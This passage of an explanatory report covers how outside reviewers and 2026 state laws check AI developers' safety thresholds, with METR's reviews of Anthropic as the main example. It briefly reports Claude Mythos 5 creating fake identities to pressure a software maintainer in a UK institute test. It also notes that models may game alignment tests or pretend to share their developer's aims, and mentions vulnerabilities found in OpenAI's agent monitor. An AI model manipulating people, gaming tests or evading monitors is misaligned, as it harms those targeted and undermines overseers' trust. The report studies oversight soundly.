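| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Publish a summary of the risk assessments and their results | Publish the new framework and a justification by 25 June | Everyone |
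| EU code of practice | Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and the reasons for releasing it | Send the AI Office the new framework and changelog by 2 June | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |

None of these rules would have delayed the release, and none requires the developer to report whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. Under the state laws, the public might not see the justification until four weeks after the release.

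Anthropic exceeded this minimum by printing both wordings in the system card on release day. The rules matter more for a developer that would rather not mention a change. OpenAI's list of changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 didn't mention that it had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models. If SB 53 had been in force and the change was material, OpenAI would have had to justify it publicly. But the developer first decides what is material, as contractors do under the federal purchasing rules.

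The ban on misleading statements could apply to how a developer describes a change, such as Anthropic calling its new weapons threshold a "clarification". If a regulator challenged such a description, the developer would probably rely on the good-faith exception, and Anthropic could point to the similar wording in its 2025 policy. A developer without similar earlier wording would find it harder to show good faith.

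A developer can also keep more than one framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. SB 53's 30-day duty applies to the compliance document, so a change to the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy might not trigger it.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to amend a threshold openly rather than breach it quietly. A developer breaks the law if it releases a model that crosses its threshold without the safeguards it promised, but probably doesn't if it rewords the threshold before release and later publishes the new version with a justification. Outsiders are still better off, because an amendment leaves a dated public record that they can criticise.

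### Requiring and organising audits

Three states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but only Illinois requires audits. An outside auditor could check whether a developer followed its framework, instead of relying on the developer's own account. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

| Law | What it does | Date | Penalty |
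| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an annual outside audit of the largest developers | From 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency write criteria for designating independent verification organisations | By 1 January 2028 | Suspension or loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry and bans unregistered AI auditors | From 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
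| Virginia HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study how to license auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 | None |

#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The audit requirement covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and build the most advanced models, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

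The act sets rules for the auditor's access, reporting results and how long to keep them, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, summarises the main terms. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. People harmed by a model can't sue under the act.

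The emergency agency will have other information to compare with the audit. Large developers must regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours.

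The auditor's main task is to check whether the developer complied with its own framework. Suppose a developer rewords a threshold in May 2028, releases a model two days later and has its audit in December. The auditor will probably compare the model's release with the wording in force at the time and find that the developer complied. A good auditor would mention the dates, but the developer hasn't broken its framework. The audit is much more useful against a developer that keeps its threshold but ignores it, or that claims to have run tests it didn't.

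The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that check company finances. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation and gave input on the Illinois and California bills. It points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company brought down by fraud, so an auditor's reputation can be a safeguard. But in Illinois the AI developer writes most of the standard its auditor applies, whereas companies don't write the accounting standards used to audit their finances.

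Illinois's fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the audit requirement, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation. By contrast, the fine for breaking the EU's rules for general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Illinois, bad publicity from an audit report may be a stronger deterrent than the fine, if the report isn't too heavily redacted.

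#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two audit laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations. These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics for those assessments. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law.

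The law explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations. An early version gave them a strong reason to, because if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That might have made audits common, but it would also have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. This protects victims better but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

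SB 813 requires an auditing organisation to list its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methodologies when it applies for designation, and to report any changes every year. This is useful because if the organisation switched to an easier benchmark, the change should appear in its next report to the agency and the legislature, though that could be many months after it had used the new benchmark. The law doesn't mention pass thresholds, but none of the other laws covered here requires auditors to disclose changes to their methods in this way.

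From 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit in the state without registering, and requires the auditor to give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't seek a job with the client during the audit or take on a client if another relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An earlier version would also have banned auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version dropped this.

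SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, a consultant hired only to confirm the benefits vendor's "96% accurate" claim would probably not have to register.

#### Timing, Virginia and Australia

California's criteria are due the same day Illinois's audit requirement begins, and California's registry may open a year later, so the first Illinois auditors may have to work out many of their own methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment, which can reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

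Virginia has moved more slowly. HB 797 directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how an agency could license AI auditors and to recommend legislation. Virginia might learn from the other two states through this study, although neither will have much experience to report by early 2027.

Australia's government has proposed a law that would require developers of the most advanced models to allow independent evaluations and quickly report incidents to the government. Parliament hadn't passed the law by 11 November 2026, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), and the proposal doesn't specify which evaluation methods would be good enough.

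### Could federal law override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order can't cancel a state law on its own. That normally takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

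Illinois and California have passed AI audit laws. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Illinois Governor Pritzker called the federal government "unwilling to step in" and California Governor Newsom asked it for robust national rules. The existing federal scheme is voluntary. According to Mills, developers can submit a model to a body within NIST for a 30-day review before release, and the executive order behind the scheme rules out mandatory licensing.

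A developer preparing for its first Illinois audit in 2028 therefore can't be sure the requirement will still be in force. There is a decent argument for one national rule, since complying with slightly different reporting duties in three states adds work without making any model safer. But if a federal law replaced the audits with another voluntary review, outsiders would again have to rely on the developer's own account.

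Illinois's act also reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so Chicago probably couldn't pass an AI audit law like New York City's.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since 2023, so its law is the best available test of whether a mandate like Illinois's will work. Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

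The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no pass threshold, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.4, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

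*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers complied. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%).

Those figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because many may not have used a tool the law covers. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor in the decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that condition. If it concludes that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, it doesn't have to commission an audit, post a notice or explain its reasoning to anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, which is what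 the researchers mean by "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have been that fair, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion over whether the law covers their tools could also explain it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If those 40 decide that the law doesn't cover their tools and so don't publish their audits, the public will see only the other 60, even though nobody has changed a threshold or falsified a number. The same kind of selection occurred when developers withdrew variants from Chatbot Arena.

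In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some uncertainty remains, partly because of the same questions about scope, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the department's review wasn't thorough.

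The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% went to the wrong place. Better call handling would help a little, but most rejected applicants don't know they have anything to complain about. They learn that an employer used a tool only if the employer posts a notice, and an employer that considers itself outside the law won't post one.

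The penalties gave employers little reason to be cautious. A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones up to $1,500 each. A company worried about discrimination lawsuits might reasonably decide that publishing a bad ratio was riskier than paying the fine.

Illinois's law avoids some of these problems. Revenue and the computing power used in training largely determine who is covered, so a developer can't easily decide that it is out of scope. The attorney general will have only a few companies to monitor, and each has to publish its audit every year, whatever the result. But an Illinois developer writes the framework that the auditor applies, which gives it a kind of discretion that New York employers lack. If it set a threshold as lenient as xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

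## What can outside reviewers establish, and how independent are they?

An outside reviewer can find out whether a developer moved a threshold, but mostly from records that the developer controls. An Illinois auditor who sees only the current safety framework and the released model can check the model against the framework. To learn whether the framework was different a week earlier, and whether the developer already knew the model's score when it made the change, the auditor needs old versions of the framework, test logs and people willing to explain them.

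The benefits agency's fourth vendor wrote a plan on 2 May that set the pass threshold at 97%. It finished five test runs on 12 June and lowered the threshold to 95% on 20 June.

| Task | Access the reviewer needs | What the reviewer could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the dated plan | The plan's history, in storage the vendor can't edit | The threshold was 97% on 2 May |
| Compare it with the logs | Complete logs of every run | The vendor advertised the best of five scores |
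| Rerun the test | Version 3.1, its settings and the test applications | Whether 96% is a typical score |
| Check the elicitation | The prompts and settings, and freedom to change them | How much the score depends on reading each application three times |
| Interview staff | Private conversations with the people who made the decision | Why the product manager chose 95% |
| Reach a separate judgement | All of the above, and knowledge of the agency's needs | Whether the software is good enough under any threshold |

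An auditor could probably do the first two tasks in an afternoon, and they are enough to show that the threshold moved. Rerunning the test takes longer and can't show this, because the software would score about 94% whatever the pass threshold was. But a rerun would help the agency decide whether to buy the software.

Outside reviewers of the largest AI models sometimes rely heavily on information from the company. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and could read its written reasoning. METR ran a few tests, including one in which the model did open-ended research and wrote a report. But it relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

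Ten days is also short for checking elicitation. When a model scores low, the reviewer has to work out whether it lacks the ability or the prompts were poor, and seeing the model's reasoning helps. To test whether a model meets a weapons threshold, the reviewer would also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal isn't evidence that the model couldn't have helped.

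Some problems can't be found by testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic disclosed, when the company's filters didn't run on contractors' conversations. The gap ended in April 2026. A reviewer who tested the public product during that time would probably have found the filters working. They would have needed the internal logs, or an employee who knew about the gap, to find it.

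Reviewers can use raw data to find smaller errors. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that people read the first, which let them see what was wrong before the correction.

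### Four levels of assurance

The term "third-party audit" can cover anything from a week with a chatbot to months inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At Level 1, an auditor examines a particular system with limited time and access, much as outside evaluators often do today. At Levels 2 and 3, the auditor gets progressively deeper access and relies less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous verification designed to withstand deception, and it should be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

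If the fourth vendor got a clean report at Level 1, the agency could conclude that the auditor had found nothing wrong in what the vendor showed it. That is useful if the vendor is honest but disorganised. But if the vendor had deleted four of its five runs from the log, the auditor would see a single score of 96%.

An auditor with deeper access could compare the log with a record someone else keeps, such as the cloud provider's bill. Five runs use about five times as much computing as one, so if the vendor ran the test five times and logged one run, the bill would look too high. The vendor could run the extra tests on another account, and the auditor would then need to know about all of the vendor's computing. The highest level is so demanding because the auditor has to look for evidence the vendor has tried to hide, as well as check the evidence it hands over.

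METR acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices at the time wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Its later work at Anthropic went much deeper but still fell far short of Level 4, because the company could decline individual requests.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The most detailed public example of an outside review of a threshold concerns the one Anthropic has for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards. The threshold is meant to give early warning of this.

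The threshold is hard to measure, and its wording has changed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, defined a "dramatic acceleration" as two years of growth in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) in a single year, measured against the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and argued in that month's Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field. METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous.

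By August, the policy's test included "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on that month's Risk Report. This wording leaves open when the "pre-AI-assisted" period ended and whether progress from other causes, such as hiring, counts towards the doubling.

#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

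METR then used the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both are accurate, but only "roughly two" shows that the result is too close to the threshold to tell whether it was crossed. Similarly, the fourth vendor's customers could not tell from the word "passed" that its result was also this close.

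#### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, but for this assessment they neither asked for nor received access to try those models. That was a reasonable choice, because they wanted to measure how fast a series of models was improving, and briefly trying the latest one wouldn't have shown that.

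One of their main measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The next table compares their estimates with Anthropic's. In every row but the last, a figure of 2 means twice the earlier rate of progress.

| Estimate | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significantly faster, but less than 2 |
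| Anthropic's private report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the capabilities index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index, using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |
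| Anthropic staff's average estimate of their own speed-up | 12 |

The last row comes from informal polls of staff about how much faster they did their own work with AI. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments twelve times faster may still have to wait just as long for the training run.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is the best reason to be cautious about any verdict. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so an analyst who wanted to place the company above or below the threshold could have found a respectable method for doing so. METR published the whole range, which protects readers from that kind of selection.

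Ambiguities in the threshold's wording can also affect whether it is met. METR compared the current rate with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the rate has exactly doubled and only AI's share counts, the result is 1.8, which is below the threshold. But AI was already helping researchers in the earlier period. If it had made them 10% faster, the doubled rate would be 2.2 times the rate without AI, which is above the threshold. Anthropic could have specified in advance which calculation applied.

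#### What METR concluded

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high.

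The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains the estimate of a doubling, which most but not all of the team accepted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she read the assessment and Anthropic's policy, and it looked to her as though the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

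METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. He had expected it, and he criticised people who were surprised by the report for ignoring earlier warnings from inside the companies.

The public learned three things from METR that it couldn't have learned from Anthropic's August report. The private estimate was very close to the threshold, an outside team thought the company might have crossed it by July, and progress by October was probably around twice the earlier rate. METR couldn't show readers most of the evidence, so readers have to trust how METR weighed it. The review was also late, because sixteen weeks had passed and Anthropic had newer models by the time METR published its view of the July ones.

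#### The prospectus

On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic stated in its prospectus for potential investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to have in future. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind, since Anthropic had its own data and had already said privately that a factor above two was plausible.

The day before, METR (2026) had released its contribution to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR considered the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research and development. This need not conflict with the prospectus, because a model can help people double their pace without replacing them, and the prospectus was about expected models, whereas METR had assessed an existing one. METR's observations also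 dated from 23 September, before it had finished the deeper investigation.

Anthropic had different incentives in its safety reports than in its prospectus. A company that reports crossing a threshold in a safety report may have to do more work or delay a model. In a prospectus, the company has a reason to declare the threshold met early, because investors may sue if it leaves out a serious risk. A buyer who wants to know whether a developer has crossed a threshold should therefore read what it tells investors as well as its system cards.

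### Who can edit the review?

METR did three kinds of review for Anthropic that autumn, and the company had a different power over each.

| | Check of Mythos 5.1, September | Review of misalignment risk, October | Reviews of AI research, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Mostly Anthropic's information, plus ten business days with the model | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The private Risk Report, internal data and about fifteen interviews |
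| Anthropic's power | Could edit METR's draft, but METR approved the final text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What happened | Text appeared in the system card | No redactions, minor wording changes | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight, and reported that Anthropic's feedback hadn't changed any of their conclusions.

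A company's right to veto publication makes a published review less informative, even if the company never uses it. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, vetoes the three most critical and leaves the others untouched. Readers see seven reviews, each of which can truthfully state that the company changed nothing important. They can't tell how many reviews are missing, just as visitors to Chatbot Arena couldn't tell how many variants a developer had withdrawn. There is no sign that Anthropic vetoed any METR review, but because it had the right to, readers have to trust that it didn't.

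The November terms deal with this fairly well. Anthropic could remove confidential facts, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether any finding depended heavily on those facts. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the withheld evidence, but they know roughly what is missing.

A company may redact more of a review because it showed the reviewers more, so more redactions don't always mean it was less open. The October reviewers had read only one document, while METR's November team had seen training data, internal forecasts and scores for unreleased models, so Anthropic had much more to remove from its review.

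The terms changed because Anthropic changed its policy. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members and can publish without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under the earlier terms and expected different ones to govern future work.

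### Payment, scope and conflicts of interest

In its October announcement, Anthropic also says evaluators should have the expertise to notice when a test goes wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. It says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it for money or for their operations.

METR took no payment for its November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly for data analysis. But a reviewer can depend on access as much as on fees. METR's work is valuable because it has access to companies that exclude almost everyone else, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access. Readers can't fully correct for this because they don't know what METR might have written if its access weren't at risk.

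Anthropic also had some control over the scope of the review. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an auditor can't promise to answer a question if its client can cancel that part of the review. Because the change was disclosed, later reviewers at least know to ask for that check.

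One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic but declined its offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, because AI companies often want to hire the people best able to judge their research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's ties to the industry disqualify it. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

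Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority to stay when the company under review wants it to leave. His argument about independence is harder to settle. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Two months after Gyges made his argument in September, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company might have crossed its own threshold. METR therefore doesn't approve whatever it sees, though nobody outside can know whether reviewers with fewer friends at the company would have been harsher.

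Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the managers running the partnership might not want to explain the loss. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose business if a report frightened its customers.

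According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than this arrangement. If several developers paid into a common fund and another body assigned the reviewers, a strict reviewer wouldn't lose work to a lenient one. There are no standards yet for how such evaluators should be paid, what they should see or how they should report what they find.

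### What government institutes can do

Governments can pay for testing, so the testers don't have to rely on developers' fees. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is helping GSA test models for federal buyers, and the UK has its AI Security Institute. These bodies can also find problems that no threshold covers. For example, Anthropic later confirmed that in a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

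A government institute would be a good place to deposit a dated test plan. The developer could send it the threshold before testing and the score afterwards, and the institute could publicly confirm that the threshold came first without revealing how to build a weapon. The hypothetical developer in *STREAM (ChemBio)* does something similar. An institute could also read an unredacted review and say whether it agreed that the redacted evidence supported the conclusion. Mowshowitz endorses a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

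But government funding doesn't guarantee independence from the government. The Home Office took about eight months to publish the National Physical Laboratory's report on police face-matching software. A government that wants to attract AI companies, or already uses a model, may be slow to publish unfavorable findings about it. The US federal review before release is voluntary, so developers with the most to hide can decline it.

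### Four objections to outside review

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for large developers. METR's November assessment took about 2.5 people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. In 2025 METR found nine companies with capability thresholds in their safety policies. At that rate, reviewing one threshold at each company four times a year would take 990 person-weeks, enough work for about 22 full-time staff. If each staff member cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $11 million. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture. Small vendors can't afford similar reviews, but the benefits agency would learn most of what it needs from the dated plan and the complete logs.

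The shortage of people is a harder problem, because those 22 reviewers would need to understand how companies train their most advanced models, and most people who understand this already work for the companies. According to METR's front page, it also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. So when a government office and an outside evaluator reach the same conclusion, they may be relying on some of the same experts.

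A short review can also leave its findings unresolved, because confirming that problems were fixed requires another round of testing. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. According to a summary on Bot Mutiny, OpenAI later said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but METR hadn't verified this.

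Developers also have a real reason for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The concern about helping other laboratories is strong here, because the danger under review was that AI progress might become too fast.

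Outside reviewers who hold confidential information give attackers another target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. It already restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by code names, according to its account of its confidentiality rules (METR, 2026).

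Developers have a much weaker reason to keep the date of a threshold change secret than to keep their training methods secret. A competitor could learn a lot from Anthropic's training methods but almost nothing from when the company chose its definition of a doubling. A developer could let its reviewer publish each version of a threshold, its date and the result under it, while keeping the underlying evidence confidential.

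The last objection is that outside review may reassure people more than it should. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. Companies rarely make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure it. Good scores on alignment tests might only mean that a model has learned to game them. An honest auditor with full access can still run a bad test, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about evaluations implies.

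Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, because society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Her argument also applies to METR, which has conceded that the redactions make the public depend too much on its judgement.

Outside reviews, like developers' own results, lose detail as others repeat them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That is a fair summary for a news story, but it omits the estimate's wide range and its restriction to well-specified tasks.

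In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report. A summary that said only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be misleading.
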